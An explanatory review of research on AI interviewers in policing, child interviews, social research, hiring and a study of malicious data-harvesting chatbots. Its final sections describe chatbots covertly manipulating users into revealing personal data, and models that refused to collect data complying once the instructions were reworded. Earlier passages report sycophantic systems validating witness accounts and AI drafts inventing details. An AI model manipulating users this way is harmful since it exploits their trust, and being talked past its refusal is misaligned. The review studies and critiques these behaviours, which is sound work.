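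Immediately after giving their first account, people interviewed by a human rated their confidence in what they had recalled at 3.47 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for those interviewed by ChatCharlie. Over the following week, the first group's confidence fell sharply, while the ChatCharlie group's stayed about the same. Neither group's confidence predicted how accurate they were. Dando and Adam tentatively suggest that a friendly interviewer makes witnesses feel surer of themselves. If so, a chatbot's lack of charm could be an advantage, since it would be less likely to raise witnesses' confidence.

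Nobody gave the participants false information during the week, so the experiment tested whether an early account protects against forgetting, not whether it protects against the misinformation effect. Dando and Adam also don't say whether Adam knew each person's group when she interviewed them. If she did, she might have unintentionally encouraged some people more than others, although checks on a sample of her interviews found that she kept closely to the protocol.

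### Interviews with children

Open questions matter even more with children, who are more likely to go along with an adult's suggestion. In abuse cases, a child's account may also be the only evidence. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, tested whether ChatGPT could question children aged 6 to 8. The 78 children each watched a short video of a man and a child playing together and taking photographs. ChatGPT then questioned 40 children, and untrained university students questioned the other 38. An assistant typed the children's answers into ChatGPT and read its questions aloud. ChatGPT and the students had nearly identical written guidelines, which included always trying to use open questions.

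Neither ChatGPT nor the students managed this. Of ChatGPT's questions, 63% were closed, compared with 58% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance. By the researchers' strict definition, only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was fully open, compared with 27 of the students' 872. Both asked directive questions, such as "What did they photograph?", more often than open ones, and the researchers also count these as good practice. (Cooke and Wheatcroft used "directive" for questions that press for an answer.) Open and directive questions together made up almost the same share for both, 29% for ChatGPT and 27% for the students.

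ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23. The children gave ChatGPT an average of 8.5 different correct details and the students 7.5, but the difference was not significant. ChatGPT got about twice as many correct details per question. It also drew out fewer false details in total, but not fewer per question, so the lower total may only reflect that it asked fewer questions. Sun and colleagues think it often stopped too early. Because of the typing, ChatGPT took 8.6 seconds to ask each question, compared with 3.5 for the students, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have helped the children remember.

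Another weakness is how the researchers assigned children to interviewers. ChatGPT interviewed a child unless a student interviewer had booked the same time slot. Sun and colleagues call this random assignment, but the children who came at popular times may have differed from the rest. The study also used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the 63% figure is weak evidence of how well current models follow an instruction to ask open questions.

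A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), separated building rapport from asking about the event. In its first experiment, either a language model or a human came up with the rapport-building questions, and all the children then answered the same memory questions. Children talked more when the model supplied the rapport-building questions and later recalled the event more accurately, though they liked both interviewers equally. This is surprising because the designers of ChatCharlie and its forerunner left out most rapport-building, doubting that a chatbot could do it well.

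The second experiment kept the rapport-building the same and let each interviewer choose the memory questions. This time the human interviewers were trained, and they used more open prompts than the model did. The model's questions drew out more correct details per question on average, but the children also made more errors about central parts of the event, which are the errors most likely to matter in a criminal case. The UN-affiliated European Institute for Crime Prevention and Control (HEUNI) announced the study in *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) and concluded from it that AI should support trained interviewers without replacing them.

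### GPT-4 with a witness protocol

In their robbery study, Zhou and colleagues guided GPT-4 with a protocol for interviewing witnesses. This didn't improve people's scores on the facts, but the test only asked them to answer yes, no or unsure to 50 questions about the video. It didn't measure the main benefit of a good interview, which is helping people bring up details that nobody has named. The test may also have been too hard, since both groups averaged about 24 and guessing yes or no every time would score about 25 on average.

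With the guided version, people who felt they understood the event more clearly tended to have higher factual scores (a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With ordinary GPT-4, people who felt clearer about the event instead tended to judge the intruder more harshly. However, Zhou and colleagues don't report testing whether the two groups' correlations differed, and in groups of 15 and 13 people, a correlation can be significant in one and not the other by chance.

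The study deliberately had no group without AI because its purpose was to compare two ways of setting up the same model. On a scale from 3 to 21, where higher is more favourable, users of ordinary GPT-4 gave the intruder an average of 8.2, and users of the guided version gave him 10.0. Without knowing how people would have judged him after writing without AI, we can't tell whether ordinary GPT-4 made people harsher, the guided version made them more lenient, or both.

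One participant who used the guided version said it had asked about the shelves and people's clothes, which they would not have thought to describe. Such questions could bring out a forgotten detail or encourage a guess. Instructing the chatbot to avoid leading questions doesn't rule out guesses, because a witness may feel obliged to answer even a neutral question such as "What were they wearing?"

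### What British police use

As of December 2026, no British police force is publicly known to use a chatbot to interview witnesses. Police do use AI for other tasks. The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* lists helping to sort non-emergency calls, transcribing calls and witness statements, and filling in forms. The government doesn't currently support using AI to answer emergency calls. In March 2026, the National Police Chiefs' Council announced in *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* that West Yorkshire Police had become the first force in England and Wales to adopt a system that analyses past calls to its control room.

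In a pilot in Hertfordshire, an officer interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video, and an AI system then transcribed the conversation and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The AI did not choose the interview questions, but it chose many of the words in the statement. The officer and the victim had to agree on the final wording before the victim signed.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the first version of this system wrote in an academic style and used words that witnesses don't normally use. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, including any swearing. The drafts also contained small omissions and errors, including some details the AI had made up. The system helped people who had difficulty writing statements, but experienced officers wrote better statements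 than it did, and the extra checking took up some of the time saved. Its developers have since produced a second version, which Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected to do better.

By August 2026, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing statements for court, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). A detective in Derbyshire was under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions were under review.

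Witnesses can also use chatbots on their own. In *R v FGD*, a case that reached the Court of Appeal in June 2026, a search of a complainant's phone found AI-written practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the court held this was impermissible coaching. Lawyers at the firm Dechert point out that even an honest witness might come to remember a "stronger" version of events after rehearsing this way.

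### Early accounts and forensic standards

Milne and May think AI could be useful in interviewing, for example through chatbots that take first accounts from many witnesses or prompts that help officers ask open questions. But they object that police are adopting AI without the kind of testing that interview methods went through over several decades. In their own ongoing research, they report, people remembered less accurately after using a sycophantic AI system that validated and elaborated on their accounts. They also say that nobody yet knows how such systems affect children, trauma survivors or people with cognitive disabilities, or whether errors build up as an account passes through several AI tools. If an AI interview misleads jurors, this may come to light only in court, long after it is too late to repeat the interview properly.

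But waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because witnesses forget. In an experiment cited by Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, people interviewed three weeks after a staged incident recalled about 43% fewer details than people interviewed immediately. A chatbot can question a hundred witnesses as easily as one, and it may be the only way to preserve those details if no officer can take an early account.

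These two arguments are mostly about different kinds of chatbot. Milne and May's evidence concerns systems that react to a witness's account and add to it, as Chan and colleagues' generative chatbot did. The evidence for early accounts comes mainly from ChatCharlie, which asks set questions. Where a witness would otherwise give no early account, there is a fairly strong case for trying something like ChatCharlie, as long as someone checks that its questions don't include unestablished facts. The case is much weaker for letting a language model choose the questions or comment on the answers.

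Even for ChatCharlie, one experiment isn't enough to justify general use. The participants were mostly young adults who had calmly watched a film of a non-violent crime at a computer. Dando and Adam also point out that describing a person can sometimes make a witness worse at recognising them in a line-up, and that recalling some details can make people forget related ones. They didn't test for either effect, and a police force would want to know about the first before asking witnesses to describe a robber to a chatbot.

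## AI interviewers in social research and hiring

Social researchers and employers use AI interviewers to ask people about their opinions, lives and work. A survey can reach thousands of people but usually offers them fixed answers. Human interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, but these interviews take a lot of time and money. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) puts the cost of 150 half-hour AI interviews at about $5,000, including payments to participants. Human interviewers were so expensive that the study used them for only 24 of 317 people.

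### How an AI interviewer works

An AI interviewer starts from a topic guide written by a researcher. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which the guide lists the main questions in order, and the researcher can require the system to ask them word for word. After each answer, a language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far and any examples in the guide. The system checks before each follow-up whether the person has refused to answer, and after each one whether it has asked enough about the topic to move on. If the person has already touched on the next main question, the system can reword it to begin with a short paraphrase of what they said.

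The guide, the follow-up rule, the paraphrase and the stopping rule determine how the researcher and the model share control of the interview. In this system, the researcher controls the main topics and the model controls most of the rest. Other systems give the model only broad themes and let it write all the questions.

Suppose a student tells an AI interviewer that she fell behind in statistics but didn't ask her lecturer for help. The interviewer could ask an open question, such as "What was going through your mind when you decided not to ask?" Or it could suggest a reason by asking, "Were you worried about looking stupid?" She might answer the second question with "a bit, I suppose", and the interviewer might reply, "So embarrassment held you back." If she doesn't object, the transcript will give embarrassment as her reason, even if her main reason was that the lecturer's office hours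 clashed with her job.

Ordinary surveys can also shape what people say. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, point out that a list of fixed answers can suggest ideas that people would not have raised themselves. For their own interviews with people in Germany about migration, they told the model to take no position and to ask follow-up questions that didn't steer people toward an answer.

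### A comparison with human interviewers

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AInterviewer with two human interviewers who had some training but were not experts. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with the AI or one of the humans, and told the students which they would get. The AI and the humans were given the same instructions, which included avoiding leading questions, and the same interview guide about times when students had needed help with their studies. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

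| | AI interviewer (20 students) | Human interviewer (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, average | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written in the whole interview, average | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer, average | 112 | 150 |
| Length of interview, median | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| How relevant the answers were (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
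| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI drew out 65% more text in about the same time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce each question. The human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question, a delay they wouldn't have had face to face. The researchers also capped the number of questions at 44, and seven of the AI interviews reached that limit.

With so few students, the longer answers to human interviewers could be due to chance. The difference in specificity could be too, but that doesn't show that human and AI interviewers got equally specific answers. The results are compatible with an AI advantage of up to about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, or a human advantage of up to about 0.7, which would matter to a researcher who wanted concrete stories. The finding on relevance is firmer, because the data rule out a difference of more than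 about a tenth of a point. However, nearly every answer got the top score, so the measure could only separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

The five students who skipped questions did so 22 times in total. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its follow-ups may have become repetitive. They count the skipping against the AI, but it may also have had a benefit, because a student who feels free to skip a question is less likely to make up an answer.

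The study used a small model that could run on the researchers' own computers, so larger models may do better. Its results also cover the system only after the researchers fixed it. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long, off-topic passages, and the researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews.

### Breakdowns and trust

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an AI interviewer that had only a guide and brief instructions. Their InterviewBot, which ran on a 2025 voice version of GPT-4o, interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. Of its 428 turns, only 21 were follow-ups that simply asked for an example or more detail. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 66 contained two or more, although the bot had been instructed to ask one at a time. Students often answered the first and ignored the rest. The bot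 also interrupted students, left long silences and ended one interview while the student was still engaged.

AInterviewer asked many follow-up questions, sometimes reaching the limit, while InterviewBot rarely asked for more detail. A likely reason is that AInterviewer has a separate step for writing follow-ups, while InterviewBot's single set of instructions left GPT-4o to decide whether to probe or move on. How thoroughly an AI interviewer explores an answer may therefore depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

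More than a quarter of InterviewBot's turns were bare acknowledgements. Students found its repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow, but some felt it was listening when it paraphrased what they had said. Sometimes it praised an answer and added claims the student hadn't made. When one student suggested that companies might use AI to produce data and train staff, the bot called these great examples and said AI could also speed up learning and improve accuracy. This is a mild form of the confirming feedback that the AI police interviewer gave, applied to an opinion instead of a memory. Zhang and colleagues recommend praising people's effort without judging their position. Their study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the bot's comments changed anyone's views.

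Five of the 15 students said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel watched or judged. Another said they hadn't felt the need to go into depth. The students' trust also depended on what they thought was at stake. Several brought up job interviews without being asked, and one said an AI interview suggested that the company hadn't had time to sit down with them. The researchers recruited this small group partly through their own contacts, and the person who asked for feedback had helped to build the bot.

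### Letting people choose the next topic

StorySage, a system that interviews people about their lives and writes their autobiographies, gives users back some control. They can skip questions, choose topics for the next session and edit the draft after each one. In a study by Talaei, Hippler and colleagues (*StorySage*, 2025), 14 people rated the system and another 14 rated a simpler version that used a fixed list of life-story questions and had no topic menu or editing tool. The median rating for how well people could guide the interview was two points higher for StorySage on a seven-point scale. The simpler version also had a weaker memory and tended to repeat questions, so the choice of topics may explain only part of the difference.

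Some users still had trouble with StorySage's follow-ups, and one said she had to force it to change the subject because it asked too much about one topic. Users also noticed that both versions sometimes exaggerated the emotion in their memories, and one said the writing didn't sound like her. Choosing the topic doesn't let users control how the model describes what they say, so they also need to be able to correct the text.

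### Job interviews

Job applicants usually have less freedom to skip a question or change the subject. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied interviews for customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the human recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter then decided whether to offer the job, based on the interview and a standardised test.

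| Share of all applications | AI interviewer (40,103) | Human interviewer (13,557) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The AI's group received 12% more offers than the human interviewers' group, or about one extra offer per hundred applications. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to increase offers. The AI's group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there a month later. Among those who started, about 82% in both groups stayed for a month, so the AI group's advantage arose before the first day of work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among people who started, those the AI interviewed were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to people who accepted an offer.

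Jabarian and Henkel also analysed transcripts from 34,109 applications. The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters, and it covered at least ten topics in 50% of interviews, compared with 25% for recruiters. They conclude that the AI collected more information relevant to hiring. However, some of the difference arose because recruiters ended more interviews early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Recruiters did this in about a quarter of their interviews and the AI in about 7%.

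Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews more generously. They had conducted the human interviews themselves, so they always knew which kind they were scoring. They gave higher scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation can reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job. But if recruiters had just become more lenient, we would expect the extra people they hired to do worse. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

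An interview that works better for an employer isn't necessarily better for the applicant. Applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel treat this as a good sign because, in the human interviews, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. But applicants also ask questions to find out whether they want the job.

Most applicants didn't seem to mind the AI. When they had a choice, 78% chose it, although they had lower test scores on average than those who didn't. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. The paper discloses that he took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

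### Eighty thousand interviews by one model

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has used AI interviews on a larger scale. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, it invited Claude's users to discuss their hopes and fears for AI with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude set up to conduct interviews. In one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, everyone got the same main questions, and Claude adapted the follow-ups to their answers.

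Many participants in Anthropic's interviews first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what they hoped this would make possible, some talked about spending more time with their families. Anthropic interprets this second answer as what they really wanted. That may well be right, since people often start with the most obvious answer. But the question assumes that people want productivity for the sake of something else, and "my family" is an easy and respectable answer. Anthropic could test whether the question influenced the answers by asking half the participants what they hoped productivity would make possible and asking the other half only to say more.

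Claude asked about hopes first, then about concerns that would count against them. Anthropic acknowledges that this order could also have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and concerns. However, it found that some hopes went with the matching fear much more often than others did, which the order alone wouldn't explain.

Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, although staff reviewed the ones that Anthropic published. If Claude tends to see family life behind a wish for efficiency, that could affect both the follow-up questions and the analysis. The participants were active Claude users, so they don't represent the general public.

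### Is a longer account a truer one?

Collecting more text doesn't make it more accurate. Someone who has to answer 31 questions may remember more, or may start inventing reasons for things they did without much thought. Specific answers aren't necessarily true, because people can invent details. In tests of StorySage with simulated users, an AI judge found that 99% of the claims in the autobiographies it wrote matched what those users had said. This is a useful check on the writing, but it can't show whether a real user's memories are accurate.

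Researchers can check a witness's memory of a film against the film, but they have no such recording of why a student didn't ask for help. They can still look for signs that the interviewer influenced her answer, for example by interviewing her again a week later, as in the memory experiments. If she no longer mentions embarrassment, it may have come from the follow-up question, or she may have changed her mind. If she does mention it again, she may only be remembering the first interview. It would help to compare her answers with those of students whose first interviewer asked only open follow-ups.

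Researchers can also randomly assign people to different interviewers who use the same guide. If the groups give clearly different answers, at least one interviewer is probably influencing what people say. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) shows that such comparisons are practical, with five AI interviewers covering the same three topics in studies with 450 people. Ideally, at least one interviewer should be human, because language models trained on similar text may share habits that influence answers in the same way.

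A third check is to show interviewees the summary and let them correct it. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 61 of 66 submissions contained a summary in the expected format, but the paper concludes that such AI-written material still needs checking. Interviewees are the best judges of whether a summary reflects what they meant, but they may accept one that sounds better than what they said. Asking "What is wrong or missing here?" will probably catch more errors than asking whether the summary is accurate. Researchers should also keep the original answers so that they can read them before the model's summary.

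Later behaviour is sometimes a better test of what people say in interviews. Wuttke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI interviews helped predict what people did six months later. That suggests the answers contained some real information about those people, though it doesn't show that every reason they gave was true.

### One interviewer for everyone

Interviewer effects are differences in people's answers that come from who is asking. A student may not want to admit cheating to a lecturer, and one recruiter may be friendlier than another. An AI interviewer could reduce both problems. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) report a study with only ten researchers in which people spoke more candidly to an AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, while human interviewers were better at noticing cultural and emotional nuances. The paper also includes a larger comparison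 of AI interviews with media interviews, but the two differ in too many other ways for it to tell us much.

The hiring experiment offers stronger evidence. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Jabarian and Henkel also found that the AI interviewed more consistently than human recruiters did, while still responding to what each applicant said. They argue that this consistency removes noise, because an applicant's result depends less on which recruiter they get.

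Differences between human interviewers can be useful because their biases partly cancel out. Suppose 100 interviewers each push people's answers up or down by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, independently of one another. If they all interview the same number of people, their biases will typically shift the overall average by only 0.02 points (0.2 divided by the square root of 100). If one AI conducts all the interviews and pushes answers up by 0.2 points, the average will be 0.2 points too high however many people take part, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise. The real gap between human and AI interviewers is probably smaller, since human interviewers often share biases.

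How much a shared bias matters depends on what the interviews are for. If an AI makes every applicant sound slightly more confident, an employer can still compare them fairly, but not if it does this only for people with certain accents. A researcher estimating how many people support a policy has a problem even if the AI shifts everyone's answers in the same way. In hiring, an applicant who gets on badly with one recruiter may do better with the next, but could meet the same AI at one company after another.

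An AI interviewer's behavior can also change suddenly when its developer releases a new model. Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 shortly before their study, but with the same instructions, the new model asked too many follow-ups and lost focus, so they went back to GPT-4o. If a company had switched models midway through the study without telling them, they might have mistaken the resulting change in answers for a change in public opinion. Guven and colleagues recommend running models on researchers' own computers, where nobody else can update them. This keeps the interviewer the same but doesn't remove its biases. Researchers could look for those biases by randomly assigning people to different models and wordings of the follow-up questions, then measuring how much the answers differ.

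## Chatbots designed to draw out personal information

A chatbot can collect personal information while appearing to do something else, such as helping a user plan a holiday, whereas people in a research or job interview know that someone is collecting their answers. Users already tell chatbots a lot about themselves, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that they disclose more over time. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much more people would reveal to a chatbot built to draw them out.

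### The set-up

The researchers recruited 502 adults online, all of whom had used chatbots before, and told them the study was about their experience talking with one. Each person chatted about whatever they liked with a randomly assigned chatbot, then rated it. The researchers revealed the real purpose only afterwards, and then offered to delete people's data.

The chatbots differed in their system prompts, the instructions a language model receives before the user's first message, which the user doesn't normally see. One had ordinary instructions. A second, the direct chatbot, asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation. A third, the benefit chatbot, first gave users the help they wanted and then asked. The fourth, the reciprocal chatbot, also helped before asking, but it responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users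 that it wouldn't judge them and that the conversation was confidential. Each of the four ran on three language models, which made twelve versions with 40 to 45 users each.

The models refused when the researchers simply told them to collect personal data, but complied once the instructions were reworded, which took no programming. Several platforms let anyone publish a chatbot built from written instructions, and OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million. The experiment doesn't show how many of those, if any, secretly collect data.

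### How much people revealed

Software searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information and counted each item. Most users of the ordinary chatbot revealed almost nothing. The direct and benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than those two but more than the ordinary one. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health problems.

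Zhan and colleagues chart the number of items per person but don't state the averages. For two of the twelve versions, both running on the largest model, they report that 39 of the 40 people who used the benefit chatbot and 40 of the 43 who used the reciprocal one revealed at least one item.

News reports often repeat a more dramatic figure from a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which claims that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The release doesn't specify which groups this compares, and the figure isn't in the paper. It is probably the largest ratio between one of the data-seeking chatbots and the ordinary one. If so, it is a poor measure of how much people revealed, because the ordinary chatbot's total was so close to zero. The ratio would be 12.5 if people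 gave an average of 0.4 items to the ordinary chatbot and 5 to the data-seeking one, but also if they gave 0.8 and 10.

Much of the gap must also come from asking for personal data at all, which the ordinary chatbot rarely did in 85% of its conversations. Comparing it with the others shows that people tend to answer personal questions in a chat, but not that any particular technique persuaded them.

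Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new people a web form that invited them to share personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 12 filled in any of it, and four of those gave false information. The researchers conclude that chatbots are much better than forms at collecting data. That is probably right, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers compared the form with the two chatbot versions that had collected the most data, and the form had a button for continuing without giving any. They also compared the share of people who completed every field of the form (6%) with the share of questions that people answered in the chats (84% to 88%), which are different measures.

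### Risk, trust and false answers

After the chat, people rated how risky the chatbot seemed for their privacy and how much they trusted it. The paper presents these ratings in a chart too, so the table gives only the statistically significant differences. The last column comes from a check on 70 people who said they had given false information. The researchers could check 41 of them against the recruitment platform's records, and 40 had given false information.

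| Chatbot | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | People with confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | Lower than direct and benefit | Higher than direct and benefit | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit | Higher than ordinary and reciprocal | Lower than ordinary and reciprocal | 16 |
| Benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher than ordinary and reciprocal | Lower than ordinary | 17 |
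| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than direct and benefit | Lower than direct and benefit | No clear difference from ordinary | 4 |

King's College London and the paper both call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although it collected less than the other two. They mean that it collected a lot without alarming people or prompting them to lie. The ordinary chatbot's low number of false answers means little, because it gave people few occasions to lie. But the reciprocal chatbot asked for personal data about as often as the direct one, so the difference between their counts of false answers, 4 and 16, is more meaningful. The researchers didn't count how many true items each chatbot collected, so the direct chatbot may have collected more of those too.

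### Why the warm chatbot seemed safer

One explanation is reciprocity, the norm that people should return what they receive. When a friend confides in us, we tend to feel that we should confide in them. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity and the order of the questions both affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites later studies in which people disclosed more to chatbots that disclosed something about themselves, provided that what the chatbots said seemed relevant and appropriate.

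That condition matters because a machine has no personal experiences to share. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) found that a robot's talk about its supposed past conversations with other people had the opposite of the expected effect, and one user felt it was "trying to trick me into talking". A few of Zhan and colleagues' participants likewise found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic, though nobody complained about its supportive manner.

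This suggests that feeling heard had a stronger effect than strict reciprocity. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites evidence that people disclose more to listeners who seem warm and don't judge them. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people whose first conversation was about their feelings were more comfortable with a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger than with one that claimed to remember them. The familiar chatbot sometimes felt intrusive unless an earlier conversation had been factual.

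Spreading requests over several turns also makes them easier to answer. One participant asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and it asked how the couple had met and whether the wedding was soon. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and would marry in August, although the participant's mother opposed it. A form that asked for all this would look absurd, but in conversation each question follows from the last answer. The gradual approach may help explain why people told chatbots more than they told the form. It can't explain why the reciprocal chatbot seemed safer than the direct one, because all three data-seeking chatbots spread out their requests.

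A simpler explanation is that the reciprocal chatbot promised confidentiality, which gave users who believed it good reason to see less risk. The researchers did keep the data secure, but a real data thief's promise would be false. Because the chatbot combined the promise with sympathy, stories and a lack of judgement, finding out which of these mattered would take an experiment that varied them separately.

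### Did people notice?

In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), José Such, one of the researchers, says that users notice something odd about some of the strategies but not about the social one. The experiment measured how much people revealed and how risky, trustworthy and relevant the exchange seemed to them afterwards, but not whether they noticed anything odd. Users could have rated the risk as low because they never noticed the requests or because they noticed them and didn't mind. At least one user of the reciprocal chatbot noticed and didn't mind, writing that it had asked for some personal information, but politely, and that none of it was too sensitive.

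The participants can't have known the purpose, because the researchers hid it. No one was harmed, so we can't tell from the experiment how much damage such a chatbot would do. The participants were also paid to chat, in a single session, with a chatbot on a university's website, which may have made them more trusting.

A second experiment also found that chatbots could get people to disclose more and still be rated well. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 adults in China talk with chatbots that covertly sought particular kinds of personal information. All the chatbots had this hidden aim, including those in the comparison group, but only some used persuasive strategies. This design comes closer to separating the effect of the strategies from the effect of simply asking. Chatbots that used the strategies obtained the information they sought in 62% of conversations.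 The paper gives the comparison group's figure as 20% in one place and 33% in another, so the strategies either tripled the rate or roughly doubled it. People generally didn't detect the manipulation, and they rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. But the researchers didn't check whether what people disclosed was true, and Zhan and colleagues' results show how much that can matter.

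### Reminders and editing

People who reveal more than they intend to may benefit from seeing what they have revealed. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, tested this with a chatbot that interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, including uses they had hidden. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group of 66 submitted their answers unchanged, and another of 62 could edit the transcript freely after the interview. The remaining 60 could also edit freely, but an AI system underlined names, dates, employers and other identifying details and offered to replace each with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase, such as "local school district" for the name of the district. People could accept or ignore each suggestion.

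| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details left per 100 messages | 25 | 26 | 11 |
| Net change in identifying details after editing | – | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

Free editing did not improve privacy on average. People changed few of their messages, mostly to correct typing errors or add something, occasionally new identifying details. Yet they felt about as much in control of their privacy as the people who got suggestions, who removed far more personal information. Li and colleagues think the suggestions worked both by pointing out details that people had overlooked and by making them easy to remove, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. The quarter of people who had revealed the most removed 36% of it, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the least.

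The suggestions did not detectably reduce the usefulness of the answers. A language model scored each answer for relevance, clarity and specificity, and the margins of error make a loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Li and colleagues also report no significant difference for free editing, though their margins of error suggest that this group's answers were slightly better. The editing can hardly explain this, since people edited only 2% to 3% of their messages. A general quality score also can't show whether the answers have lost details that a particular study needs, such as school names in a comparison of schools.

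Editing a transcript afterwards protects users from later readers, but not from the chatbot's operator, who already has the original. Everyone in the two editing groups also agreed to let the researchers keep the unedited version. Against a chatbot like Zhan and colleagues', a reminder has to appear before the message leaves the user's device. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested such a reminder with ten computer science students. When a student pressed send, a panel listed names, addresses and similar details in the message and offered to remove, generalise or fake them. Without the panel, the students focused on their tasks and paid little attention to privacy. With it, they took more precautions, including some that the panel hadn't suggested. But every student used the panel in the second session, after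 practice with similar tasks, and most of the details came from the task materials rather than the students' own lives.

### When sharing is a free choice

Telling a chatbot something personal can be sensible. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks gets better treatment, and a man who can't sleep after his brother's death may be glad that someone asks about it. Doctors ask more personal questions than any chatbot in these experiments, and good ones ask warmly. Kindness and personal questions alone therefore don't make the reciprocal chatbot objectionable, though companion apps can also use the same kindness to keep people from leaving.

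Unlike the chatbot user, a patient answering a doctor's question knows roughly who will see her answer and that the doctor wants it in order to treat her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. By this standard, it can be proper for a doctor to learn how much a patient drinks but improper for an insurer to learn the same thing.

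One survey seems to count against giving the recipient and purpose so much weight. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each judge 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing seem more appropriate. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, or whether it was used for research or advertising. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to such sharing whoever receives the data. Consent did matter to participants, but it means little if people don't know what they are consenting to.

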